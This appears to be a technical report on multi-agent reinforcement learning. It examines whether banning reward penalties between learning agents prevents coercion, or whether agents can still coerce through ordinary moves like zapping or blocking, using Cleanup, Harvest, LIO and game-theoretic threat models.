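# Coercion through environment actions when learning agents are barred from penalising one another

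## How can agents reward, penalise and coerce one another?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Some algorithms also let an agent give reward directly to a co-player or take it away, which changes what the co-player learns to do. An agent that can penalise a co-player in this way can also threaten to, so a designer worried about coercion may allow gifts and forbid penalties. Even then, an agent can harm co-players by blocking a corridor, eating the last of a food supply or stopping work that others depend on. A ban on penalties may end coercion, or it may only shift it to these ordinary actions.

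### Markov games and social dilemmas

The usual model of a shared world is the Markov game, described in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where every agent stands and which squares hold apples. At each step every agent picks an action, and the state and all the agents' actions together determine how likely each next state is. Each agent also has its own reward function, which assigns it a number based on the state and everyone's actions. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action, given what it can see. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of its future rewards, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones.

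When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others improve. Many algorithms ignore this and treat co-players as part of a fixed environment. An agent that does so is called a naive learner, and a co-player can train it.

Agents whose interests partly overlap may face a social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one common version, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Du and colleagues distinguish two reasons to defect, greed and fear, and a social dilemma needs at least one of them. Greed is present when a player gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it (0 against −1). Fear is present when a player gets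 more from joint defection than from being the only cooperator (−2 against −3).

A table of four payoffs leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard, because cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and an agent must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. A sequential social dilemma keeps the payoff comparisons but applies them to whole policies played out over many steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines it for any number of players N. Write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average payoff of the cooperators, and $R_d(\ell)$ for that of the defectors, when $\ell$ of the N players cooperate. Full cooperation must be better than full defection, so $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$, and better than being a cooperator whom defectors exploit. Greed, fear or both must also give the individual a reason to defect.

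Hughes and colleagues use two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, which later researchers have often reused. In both, five agents move around a grid, each seeing only a 15-by-15 window around itself. Each apple gives a reward of 1.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water, where waste builds up. Apples grow back more slowly as the waste increases, and they stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the water. Each episode starts with more waste than that, so no agent can eat until at least one has left the field and cleaned. Cleaning earns no reward, so an agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent stays there, none of them gets anything.

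In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked rather than by cleaning. Apples grow back only near other apples. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 where three or more apples remain within two squares, 0.02 where two remain, 0.005 where one remains, and zero where none remain. An agent that picks a patch bare gets more apples for itself, but the patch then stays empty for everyone until the episode ends at 1,000 steps.

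Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are dilemmas by restricting what some agents could do. In Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in thin patches, and in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean. They then compared the returns of cooperators and defectors at each mix of the two, and the inequalities that define a dilemma held.

Every agent in both games also has a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, a heavy fine equal to the reward for fifty apples. A miss carries no penalty. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) kept the same penalties and presented the beam as a way to punish free-riders.

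Formally, a Markov game does not distinguish such a fine from other effects on reward, because reward depends on the state and the joint action, and a co-player's shot is part of the joint action. Designers draw the distinction between fines and environment actions. A peer-incentive channel is a mechanism, separate from ordinary moves, by which one agent directly changes the reward another receives. A negative reward sent through this channel is a penalty transfer. Environment actions are ordinary moves that affect a co-player's reward only through what happens in the world. The fining beam is hard to classify because the shooter has to stand near its target and aim, as with an ordinary move, but a hit takes 50 points directly from the target's reward. A ban on penalties would do little if it still allowed the beam.

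### Learning what to pay a co-player

For a peer-incentive channel in its pure form, the standard reference is Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an algorithm that Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed to help selfish agents out of social dilemmas. A LIO agent has two parts. One is an ordinary policy for acting in the world. The other is an incentive function, a second neural network, which takes in the agent's own observation and the actions of all its co-players and puts out a payment for each of them. The total reward of agent $j$ is then

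$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{i \to j},$$

its reward from the environment plus whatever the others send. The recipient's policy trains on the sum and makes no distinction between an apple and a payment.

Training repeats two steps. The agents first play an episode, and each recipient updates its policy to make actions that led to high total reward more probable. The agents then play another episode with the updated policies, and each sender adjusts its incentive function based on its score in this new episode. The score is the sender's own environment reward minus an amount that grows with the absolute size of the incentives it gave in the previous episode.

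The order matters because a payment does nothing for the sender until the recipient has learned from it. Simply adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner works badly for this reason, as Yang and colleagues argue: ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode, and the effect of a gift tends to show up many episodes later. LIO instead calculates the effect through the recipient's learning. If $\eta_i$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the sender's incentive function, $\hat\theta_j$ for the recipient's policy after its update, and $J_i$ for the sender's return, then

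$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i .$$

The first factor is how much a small change in the payments would have shifted the recipient's policy. The second is how much that shift is worth to the sender. To compute the first factor, the sender needs to know how the recipient learns, or to estimate the recipient's policy from its behaviour and simulate the update. Choosing one's behaviour for its effect on a co-player's learning is called opponent shaping, and LIO does this through payments.

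Yang and colleagues work the loop out by hand for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above. Let the sender pay $\eta_C$ when the recipient cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects. The recipient's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to

$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1 .$$

Defecting gains the recipient 1, so cooperation becomes more likely once the gap between the two payments exceeds 1. The sender gains 2 whenever the recipient switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the sender does. The sender's updates therefore push $\eta_C$ up and $\eta_D$ down by equal amounts.

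The recipient's update depends only on the gap between what it receives for cooperating and what it receives for defecting. A sender could therefore pay 1.5 for cooperation and nothing for defection, or pay nothing for cooperation and send −1.5 for defection, and the recipient's policy would change in exactly the same way. The effects on its welfare differ, however. Compared with defecting without interference, a recipient that cooperates for the payment ends up 0.5 better off, while one that cooperates to escape the penalty ends up 1 worse off. The penalty scheme also costs the sender less once it works, because a recipient that always cooperates never triggers the penalty, whereas the payment is due every round. The derivation allows $\eta_D$ to be negative, but the networks in the experiments could output only payments of zero or more.

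Yang and colleagues say it is still an open question how to keep an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

### Paying to punish

Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), an algorithm from Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, uses penalties on purpose. Agents cannot pay one another at all. When agent $i$ punishes agent $j$, the punisher pays $w_{ij}c$ and the target loses $w_{ij}\delta$, where $c$ is the unit cost, $\delta$ the unit penalty and $w_{ij}$ a weight between 0 and 1. An agent's total reward is

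$$r_i^{\text{total}} = r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,c - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}\,\delta ,$$

what the game itself gives it, less what it spends on punishing, less what punishment by others costs it.

Tang and colleagues set the weight with a separate network, trained beforehand to predict which of $j$'s possible actions would hurt $i$ the most. If the action $j$ takes scores higher than it would under an even spread across $j$'s actions, $i$ counts it as defection, and the weight rises with the score up to 1. Agent $i$ then punishes with a probability that starts at 1 and falls as punishments fail to reduce $j$'s defections.

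In a public goods game, five players each hold 1 unit and may put it into a pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally. If everyone contributes, each gets back 3, a net gain of 2. If one player holds back, each player receives 2.4, so the four contributors net 1.4 and the holdout nets 2.4, which is 0.4 more than it would have netted by contributing. Tang and colleagues set both $c$ and $\delta$ to 0.7 in this game. If all four contributors punish at full weight, the holdout loses 2.8 and ends at −0.4, and each punisher ends at 0.7. A single punisher would be enough to make holding back worse than contributing, since the holdout would end with 1.7 instead of 2. But each contributor would do better if one of the other three punished instead.

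In a variant with partial contributions, the weights were 1 for giving nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two levels of giving a little, and 0 for giving in full. At the same unit penalty, a lone punisher would take 0.70, 0.55, 0.49 and 0, respectively.

Tang and colleagues report that APC also raised collective reward in four games played on a grid. Its network identifies defection by detecting actions that hurt the punisher. In a public goods game those actions also hurt the group, so punishing them benefits everyone, but in another game an action could hurt the punisher without hurting the group. In Cleanup, for example, the most harmful thing a co-player can do to an agent that relies on apples may be to enter the field and eat them, and a punisher with this design might well penalise that. This is a guess based on the design, since Cleanup was not among the four games.

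Being able to penalise others does not by itself lead agents to cooperate or to coerce one another. The ordinary selfish learners that Hughes and colleagues trained had the fining beam and still failed to cooperate in both Cleanup and Harvest. When the researchers gave even one agent in Harvest a built-in dislike of earning less than others, it fined the greedy harvesters and the apples lasted, but losses to fines were very large. Fines began to change behaviour when agents imposed them for particular conduct as it happened.

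### What makes it coercion

A penalty that depends on conduct can enforce a fair rule or serve as extortion. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of agents built on language models, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe coercion as changing a target's incentives "by threatening and imposing costs". They distinguish it from persuasion, which works through arguments and framings, and from deception, which works through false beliefs. Their description is too broad for a grid world, where agents constantly harm one another, mostly by getting in each other's way. A narrower definition of coercion is getting a co-player to comply with a demand by making harm to it depend on refusal.

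The demand is the behaviour the coercer wants from the target. Agents in Cleanup cannot talk, so the demand may exist only as a pattern in which an agent fires whenever its co-player leaves the river and holds its fire while the co-player cleans. The harm is a loss to the target compared with being left alone.

Contingency measures how much harm depends on refusal. It is the probability of harm after refusal minus the probability of harm after compliance. If the agent fires nine times in ten when the cleaner leaves and one time in ten when it stays, the contingency is 0.8. If it fires half the time in either case, the contingency is zero, and the shots give the cleaner no reason to stay.

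An agent usually loses reward by carrying out a threat (1 point for the fining beam, $c$ in APC), so a target that reasons ahead may doubt the threat's credibility. A naive learner doesn't reason this way. It assigns a low value to leaving the river because it has often lost points after leaving, so a threat's credibility among such agents depends mostly on how consistently it has been carried out before. APC would therefore be poor at extortion, because its probability of punishing drops against a co-player that never gives way. Tang and colleagues designed it this way to keep the punisher from losing reward on ineffective punishment.

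Plain competition differs from coercion because it involves no demand. When two agents in Cleanup run for the same apple, the loser misses out, but the winner was trying to get the apple, not to change what the loser does next.

An offer does not harm an agent that refuses it. Suppose an agent in the field sends its co-player 2 points each time the co-player clears some waste. If the co-player refuses, it is no worse off than before. But the baseline for that comparison can shift as agents learn. If the payments have run for thousands of episodes and the co-player has settled at the river because of them, stopping them leaves it worse off than it was with the payments it has come to rely on. This report measures harm against being left alone, so the arrangement still counts as an offer. Someone who cares more about dependence than about gifts could choose a different baseline.

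Punishment of free-riding is hard to distinguish from coercion. Suppose four agents take turns cleaning the river and fine a fifth, which only eats, until it takes its turn. They make a demand and harm the fifth agent if it refuses, and it has every reason to expect that harm. Now suppose a single agent sits in the field eating and fines a co-player every time that co-player leaves the river. This case has the same elements, with the same beam and perhaps the same contingency, so these elements alone don't distinguish the two cases.

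The two cases differ in what is demanded. The four ask the fifth to do what they already do themselves, and each member is better off when everyone complies than when everyone free-rides, which is the condition $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$ from the definition of the dilemma. The lone eater demands work that it never does, and its co-player gets nothing for cleaning. Some readers will call the first case coercion too, though justified, and the wording Smith and colleagues use would cover both. Under either name, a rule that takes the beam away from the eater also takes it away from the four.

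Agents may still be able to coerce one another if a designer removes the fine. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test games for groups of agents, includes a seven-player Clean Up in which the beam removes the player it hits from the game for 50 steps instead of fining it. The hit changes the target's reward only through the apples it would have eaten in that time, so firing is an ordinary move, unlike the old fine. The eater in the field could still fire whenever the cleaner leaves the river and hold its fire while the cleaner works.

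Yang and colleagues had already noted that agents can influence one another through ordinary moves when they compared LIO with an older method of opponent shaping, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent cannot send payments, so it influences a co-player's learning only through the effects of its own moves on the environment. They saw this as a handicap, because an agent that must shape others with its moves is less free to use them for anything else. An agent barred from penalising others would have the same handicap, since it would have to stand in the right place and spend its steps on the threat. Channel substitution is the use of environment actions to make threats that a restriction has removed from the peer-incentive channel, and the value of a ban on penalties depends on how well this substitution works.

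## What does a ban on penalties remove, and what does it leave?

Restricting a peer-incentive channel changes only what co-players may send to an agent $j$. The rest of $j$'s total reward is the environment reward $r_j^{\text{env}}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which depends on the state $s$ and on every agent's move, $a_1$ to $a_N$. A co-player's move can therefore lower this reward even when nobody may send anything. If most of the harm that co-players can do comes from their moves, a ban that stops every penalty can still protect $j$ very little.

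### Limits on what agents may send

The simplest ban allows only payments of zero or more, so payments can never bring agent $j$'s total reward below its environment reward. The ban does not limit how far the environment reward itself can fall. A sender can also withhold a payment, which steers the recipient's learning as a penalty would.

A ban on penalties has to apply to the payment itself, not just to a quantity used to compute it. LASE, a gifting algorithm from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), lets each agent give away fractions of its own reward. The fractions lie between 0 and 1 and grow with how much the recipient's last action helped the giver. When an action hurt the giver, the formula can produce a negative fraction, which would take reward from the other agent, so LASE replaces it with zero. But an agent that earned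 −2 in one step and gave away 0.3 of it would pass on −0.6, which is a penalty. This should be rare because LASE gives only in response to helpful actions, but the limit on fractions doesn't rule it out.

A cap limits the size of each reward one agent can give another. LIO's incentive network ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the result by a constant $R_{\max}$. Yang and colleagues set $R_{\max}$ to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. They chose these values so that a reward could outweigh whatever the recipient loses by cooperating, rather than to keep rewards safe. The cap also applies only to one sender at one step, so a single sender can give 100 points over a 50-step episode of Cleanup, and in a larger group every co-player could do the same. Harm from ordinary moves has no such cap. The versions of Cleanup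 and Harvest in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still include a fining beam that takes away 50 points per hit, and a LIO agent giving the maximum of 2 points per step would need 25 steps to make up for one hit.

LIO charges agents according to the size of the rewards they send to others. Yang and colleagues multiplied this charge by a weight of 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup, where an agent that sends 100 points is charged about 0.01. They found that the weight had to be set carefully, because a high charge pushes the rewards sent to zero before either side has learned what those rewards do.

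The charge applies only to the incentive function. Yang and colleagues designed it this way deliberately, arguing that the policy doesn't choose the incentives and so shouldn't be charged for them. The charge therefore can't discourage a hostile move. It also couldn't replace a ban on penalties. If a designer allowed both gifts and penalties, the charge would fall mostly on gifts, because a sender seldom has to carry out a penalty when the threat of it works.

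Other designs take more reward from the giver or set a budget. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compares three rules for gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses exactly what it gives. Under a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 points per episode without losing any reward of its own, and under a replenishable budget, it earns one point to give for every two apples it picks. A budget limits the total an agent can give over an episode, which LIO's cap does not. Researchers still use both the zero-sum rule and the fixed budget, for instance in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026).

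The last option is to let the recipient refuse a reward. LIO does not allow this, so every reward enters the recipient's learning, whether or not it benefits the recipient.

### The missing beam in LIO's Cleanup

LIO's limits don't restrict the ordinary policy, so what its agents could do to one another depended on the moves each game allowed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one harmful move, defection, which lowers the other player's payoff by 2 whatever that player does. Two LIO agents playing it ended near mutual cooperation, with a joint reward of about −2 per round.

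In Escape Room, agents stand between a lever and a door. An agent loses 1 point for moving and gets 10 at the door if enough others pull the lever. Ordinary learners either stay put or all go to the door. LIO agents divide the two roles, and their joint reward comes close to the maximum, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. An agent can hurt another only by failing to pull the lever.

Cleanup might have been a harder test, since the original game gives every agent a beam to fire at the others. Yang and colleagues trained two agents on small maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. One became a cleaner, and the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected far more than ordinary learners, which cleaned but then competed for the apples, and they came close to a centrally trained pair that maximised joint reward. The payments also depended on conduct.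 In tests with scripted partners, the apple-picker paid much more for successful cleaning than for shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, though late in training it began to pay for misses too.

But the LIO researchers had disabled the tagging beam, which in their version of the game would have removed its target for a number of steps. They had also fixed all the agents facing up, unable to turn. They say they wanted to concentrate on the shared-resource problem, which is unrelated to coercion, and that an agent that could turn might stay among the apples and clean the river from there. Still, the changes meant that an apple-picker could reward its partner for cleaning but could not shoot it for leaving the river. LIO's results in Cleanup show that agents can divide work through gifts when they have almost no other means of pressure, but not whether they would have turned to the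 beam for coercion if it had been available.

LIO might not have used the beam as a threat even if it had been available. Its policy, unlike its incentive function, learns only from what follows within an episode. It could learn to shoot a rival to get its apples, but the algorithm would not teach it to shoot now so that its partner stays at the river in later episodes. Channel substitution is more likely in an agent that shapes its co-players through its moves, as LOLA does, or in one that applies LIO's kind of learning to moves as well as payments.

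Later papers on incentives mostly kept the harmless version of the game. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) reuses the 7-by-7 map with six actions: four directions, waiting and cleaning. *IQ-Flow* (2023), in which a central designer rather than other agents provides the incentives, also uses LIO's two-player set-up. LASE's version of Cleanup removes the cleaning and tagging beams, so an agent cleans by walking onto the waste. In the Stag Hunt used in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents choose only between hunting and foraging. An agent can still hurt its partner by foraging while the partner hunts alone, but it has no separate attack.

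LASE did face a harmful move in another game, Coin Game, where two agents pick up red and blue coins for 1 point each, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LASE agents avoided the outcome in which both take every coin, which is some evidence that gifts can limit a harmful move. But taking a coin is profitable in itself, so an agent may do it without making a threat. An agent using it as a threat would take the other's coins only after some refusal, and the researchers measured joint reward, which can't reveal that pattern.

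The best test of gifts alongside a weapon came slightly before LIO. Lupu and Precup put ten agents in Harvest and gave each a gifting beam and a laser that removes its target for 25 steps. Gifting nearly disappeared under all three gifting rules, but tagging persisted. With or without gifts, the agents eventually stopped overharvesting, largely because tagging left few enough of them in play for the apples to grow back.

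Agents in training sometimes act at random, so under the zero-sum rule they sometimes gave gifts by accident and lost a point each time if anyone stood in range. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned early to tag whoever stood in front of them partly to avoid these losses. More agents were out of play early in training under this rule than under the other rules, though they later fired less often and aimed better. Their early skill at tagging helped them avoid the collapse in apples that happened under the other rules. If the explanation is right, taking a point for each gift made a harmful ordinary move more attractive. This wasn't coercion, because the agents could not tell one another apart or see one another's actions directly, so a shooter could hardly single out a co-player for what it had done. It does show that harmful moves can persist when the channel between agents allows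 only gifts.

### Exploitation without a threat

Under a ban on penalties, an agent can also end up badly off without anyone threatening it. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which could receive payments but not send them, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and their joint reward settled near −3. In the game's own payoffs, that outcome gives the learner −3 and the LIO agent 0, whereas mutual defection would have given the learner −2.

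The learner can still gain by cooperating if the LIO agent pays it more than 1 per round. Below that it loses, and nothing in LIO keeps the payment above 1 once the learner has learned to cooperate. In either case, the LIO agent defects whatever the learner does, so the contingency is zero and there is no threat. The learner cooperates because payments trained it to, though it could go back to defecting and would gain 1 by doing so without the payments.

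An asymmetric Escape Room gives a clearer case. One agent can earn 10 at the door, and the other can only pull the lever, which loses it 1, or stay where it is, which loses it nothing. With a LIO agent at the door, the joint reward came close to 9, but the lever-puller's average reward, including incentives from the other agent, was below zero, so it would have done better to stay put. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives had to offset the lever-puller's loss only early on. Later the lever-puller explored so little that it kept pulling even when the incentives no longer made it worthwhile.

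Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, proposed a way to measure this loss. For agent $i$ in episode $t$, exploitation is

$$e_t^i = \max\left(0,\; G_{t,\text{independent}}^i - G_{t,\text{incentives}}^i\right),$$

where the first return is what the agent earns when all agents learn independently, and the second is what it earns, payments included, when they can send incentives. An agent that does at least as well with incentives scores zero.

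Whether an agent counts as exploited depends heavily on how well independent learners do. In the original two-player Escape Room, they both go to the door and lose 1 each, so an unpaid lever-puller that also loses 1 counts as unexploited. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stay put and get 0, so an unpaid lever-puller counts as exploited. With LIO agents in this version, one collected the reward at the door while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped.

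The metric would miss a good deal of coercion because it measures how much an agent loses but not the cause of the loss. It would be zero, for example, if a co-player forced an agent to clean by shooting it whenever it left the river, but let it eat just enough apples to match an independent learner.

### What a right to refuse can protect

Chelărescu then gave the LIO agents an extra action, "reject reward", which discards every payment arriving at that moment. The sender still bears the cost of a rejected payment. Exploitation and cooperation both disappeared, and both agents ended at the starting position with a return of 0. Chelărescu concludes that rejecting rewards usually makes cooperation fail.

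The exploited lever-puller suffered because payments had stopped, and an agent can't reject a payment that never comes. Refusal protects an agent only earlier, when it can turn down the payments that would train it to pull the lever. The drawback is that an agent that consistently turns them down never learns the job.

The test also put refusal at a disadvantage. Pulling the lever subtracts 1 from an agent's reward and the door adds 1.1, so the two agents have 0.1 to share. A fair payment has to fall between 1 and 1.1, a narrow target while both agents are still learning. If the door added 10, far more payments would suit both agents, and refusal might do less damage.

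Chelărescu found that in Cleanup the apple-picker, which paid the cleaner, ended at about −60 and the cleaner at about +100, compared with +5 for each independent learner. With LIO's default settings, 50 steps at the cap of 2 add up to 100, so the apple-picker seems to have paid the maximum at every step for around 40 apples. LIO's tiny charge for paying would explain this, because the thesis subtracts payments in full, while the sender's own training score would deduct only 0.01 for those 100 points. A right to refuse doesn't help an agent that pays too much. When the apple-picker tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning, so even without a beam the cleaner's ordinary work gave it some leverage over its partner.

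Requiring consent doesn't always end cooperation. Kölle and colleagues let two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma share their rewards only if both agreed. When each could choose at every step whether to share, both defected without sharing, for a joint reward of −4. When they could trade lasting shares in each other's rewards, again only if both agreed, they slowly learned to cooperate and reached a joint reward of −2. The trades probably worked better because they lasted longer. An agent could end the step-by-step sharing alone, but it needed its partner's consent to trade shares back.

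Neither right would help an agent against a beam or a blocked path. An agent can refuse a payment because it arrives as a separate amount, which the recipient can set to zero before learning from it. If $j$ refuses every payment, its reward is still $r_j^{\text{env}}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which depends on the shooter's action. A frozen agent loses the apples it would have picked while it could not move, and an agent behind a blocked corridor loses whatever lay on the other side. These losses aren't payments, so the agent can't refuse them. In Lupu and Precup's Harvest, a tagged agent also can't receive gifts until it returns, so an agent can cut a co-player off from gifts by shooting it. The co-player can avoid the shot only by staying out of range, which may mean leaving the apples.

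## When can an ordinary move carry the same threat as a penalty?

A learner that trains on its total reward responds to the size of a loss and to what it did before the loss. A fine of 5 points pushes its policy in the same direction as missing 5 apples while frozen for half an episode. An ordinary move can therefore replace a penalty if it takes away more reward than complying with the demand would, and if the coercer reliably uses it after refusal and holds back after compliance.

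### How much harm is left

Harm capacity, written $L$, is the largest loss an agent can impose on a co-player with the actions it still has, when the co-player defends itself as well as it can. Let $V$ be the target's undisturbed value, the return it expects if the coercer leaves it alone, and let $\Pi$ be the set of policies still open to the coercer. Then

$$L = V - \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\,\max_{\sigma}\, J(\sigma, \pi),$$

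where $\sigma$ is the target's own policy and $J$ is the target's expected return. The subtracted term is the target's minimax value. The coercer picks the policy that leaves the target worst off, knowing that the target will reply as well as it can.

Game theorists have long used the minimax value to study punishment. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) calls it a player's reservation value because it is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player down to. No player gets less than this value in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

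Under this definition, the harm a coercer can do depends heavily on how well the target can defend itself. Suppose a worker can earn 10 in either of two apple patches, but only 5 if the coercer is waiting in the patch it chooses. A coercer that always guards the same patch does no lasting harm, because the worker learns to use the other one. If the coercer picks a patch at random each episode, the worker runs into it half the time and averages 7.5, so $L$ is 2.5. Fudenberg and Maskin note that punishers can often push a player's payoff lower by randomising. With three or more players, the punishers may push it lower still if they coordinate on a signal that the target can't see.

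Taking actions away from the coercer never lowers the target's minimax value, so a ban on penalties never increases $L$. How much the ban reduces $L$ depends on the moves that remain.

### The compliance condition

Let $c$ be the compliance cost, $p$ the probability of harm after refusal and $q$ the probability of harm after compliance. A target that refuses expects $V - pL$, and one that complies expects $V - c - qL$. Complying is better when

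$$(p - q)\,L > c .$$

The contingency, $p - q$, can't exceed 1, so no threat, however consistent, can make it worthwhile for the target to meet a demand if it would lose $L$ or more by doing so.

The condition applies to a target that knows $p$ and $q$. A naive learner has only a sample of what happened after each action, so it may give in when the condition fails or hold out when it is met. The lever-puller, for example, kept working after its payments had stopped, when working no longer served its interests.

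The condition also implies that making an outcome worse for the threatened player can help that player. Schelling (1960) derived this result from small two-player games in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a classic study of bargaining and threats. If the target loses 4 by complying with a demand and $L$ is 5, the threat works. If something raises the loss from complying to 6, the target does better to refuse, and a coercer that understands this has no reason to make the threat. The target then keeps its whole undisturbed value.

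### A worker and a coercer

Consider a worker that earns 10 points per 100-step episode when left alone, or 0.1 per step. If it cleans on demand it earns 6, so $c$ is 4, and the coercer gains 8. The coercer has two weapons. Fines can take 6 from the worker in an episode, at a cost to the coercer of 6. The coercer can also land two zaps, each of which freezes the worker for 25 steps. The 50 lost steps take 5 from the worker, and firing costs the coercer 0.6. (The numbers are invented, and actual games vary widely in freeze times and firing costs.)

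With both fines and freezes available, $L$ is 11, and banning fines cuts it to 5. If each freeze is also shortened to 10 steps, the worker loses only 20 steps, so $L$ falls to 2. The table shows which demands a coercer could enforce if it always punished refusal and never punished compliance.

| Weapons left to the coercer | Harm capacity $L$ | Worker's minimax value | Demand costing 4 | Demand costing 7 |
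|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and two 25-step zaps | 11 | −1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Two 25-step zaps | 5 | 5 | succeeds | fails |
| Two 10-step zaps | 2 | 8 | fails | fails |

The ban removes more than half of the harm capacity and stops the larger demand, a loss of 7. It does not stop a consistent coercer from enforcing the smaller demand, a loss of 4, because zaps alone were already enough.

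Barring fines does make coercion harder, though. With fines available, the demand that loses the worker 4 works at any contingency above about 0.36, so the coercer can make many mistakes. With zaps alone, the contingency has to exceed 0.8. Suppose the coercer punishes refusal nine times in ten. If it never zaps a compliant worker, refusing brings the worker 4.5 in expected harm, and the worker does better to clean. If it also zaps a compliant worker one time in five, the difference in expected harm drops to 3.5, and the worker does better to refuse. If fines were still available, the same pattern of punishment would produce a difference of 7.7, nearly twice what the coercer needs.

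The calculation simplifies by treating harm after compliance as equal to harm after refusal. A worker that spends part of its time cleaning has fewer apples to lose, so it might lose 3 instead of 5 if frozen for half the episode. The gap in expected harm would then be 3.9, and the sloppy coercer would still narrowly fail.

A ban that permits gifts lets the coercer combine a threat with a payment. If the coercer pays the worker $g$ for complying, the worker's loss from complying falls from $c$ to $c - g$. Zaps alone can't enforce the demand with a loss of 7, but it succeeds once the payment is slightly more than 2. Without a threat, the coercer would have to pay more than 7. The worker ends up with about 5, half of what it would have earned if left alone, even though the only transfer between the agents is a gift to the worker.

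### Who pays for carrying out a threat

A threat is credible if the target has reason to expect the coercer to carry it out. Schelling concentrated on threats that the coercer would rather not carry out. Once the target has refused, the coercer would lose something by punishing it and couldn't undo the refusal. The coercer gains only if the target gives in, so it would like to commit in advance to a punishment that it will want to avoid if the target refuses.

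In the example, the coercer loses 1 point for each point a fine takes from the worker, but only 0.12 for each point a zap takes. If the worker refuses, a coercer that cannot commit itself in advance is therefore much more likely to carry out a threat to zap than a threat to fine. Banning fines here removes the less credible threat and leaves the more credible one. The ban would have the opposite effect in other games, such as Cleanup and Harvest. The shooter in those games loses very little relative to the harm its fining beam does, and few ordinary moves do as much harm for so small a loss.

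Schelling points out that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. For example, a driver can deter another by threatening to smash the other's old car with a new one. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, also rejects the idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more. The threat's effect on the target depends on whether the target's own loss would exceed $c$ and how likely that loss is.

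Schelling also suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. The threatener can then carry out the first few without losing much, which makes the rest easier to believe. Zaps already come in small units. A coercer that fires once each time the worker leaves the river can demonstrate its threat many times in an episode, at little loss to itself each time, whereas a single large punishment at the end would demonstrate it only once.

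An agent can use a threat in one part of the environment to enforce a demand in another. Schelling describes two games between the same two players. In the first, each player's best choice settles the outcome, and neither can threaten the other with anything worse. In the second, both players want the same outcome. If they settle both games together, one player can threaten to spoil the outcome they both want in the second unless the other gives way in the first. In a grid world, an agent could refuse to do its share of a joint task until its partner cleans the river. Carrying out this threat would forfeit the agent's own reward from the task, so it may lose more than it would by zapping its partner. Schelling's remedies for the threatened player include settling the two games separately and handing each to a different representative who cares only about that game. A single learner that trains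 on one sum of rewards can use neither remedy.

### Repetition and the last round

In a single encounter, punishing the worker after it has refused simply loses the coercer 0.6. Over many episodes the same 0.6 can be a good investment. Suppose the worker never cleans unless it expects punishment, and that one punished episode is enough to make it clean from then on. If the coercer values a reward in the next episode at $\delta$ times the same reward now, punishing pays when

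$$\frac{8\delta}{1-\delta} > 0.6 ,$$

which holds for any $\delta$ above about 0.07. Even a very impatient coercer would go through with it.

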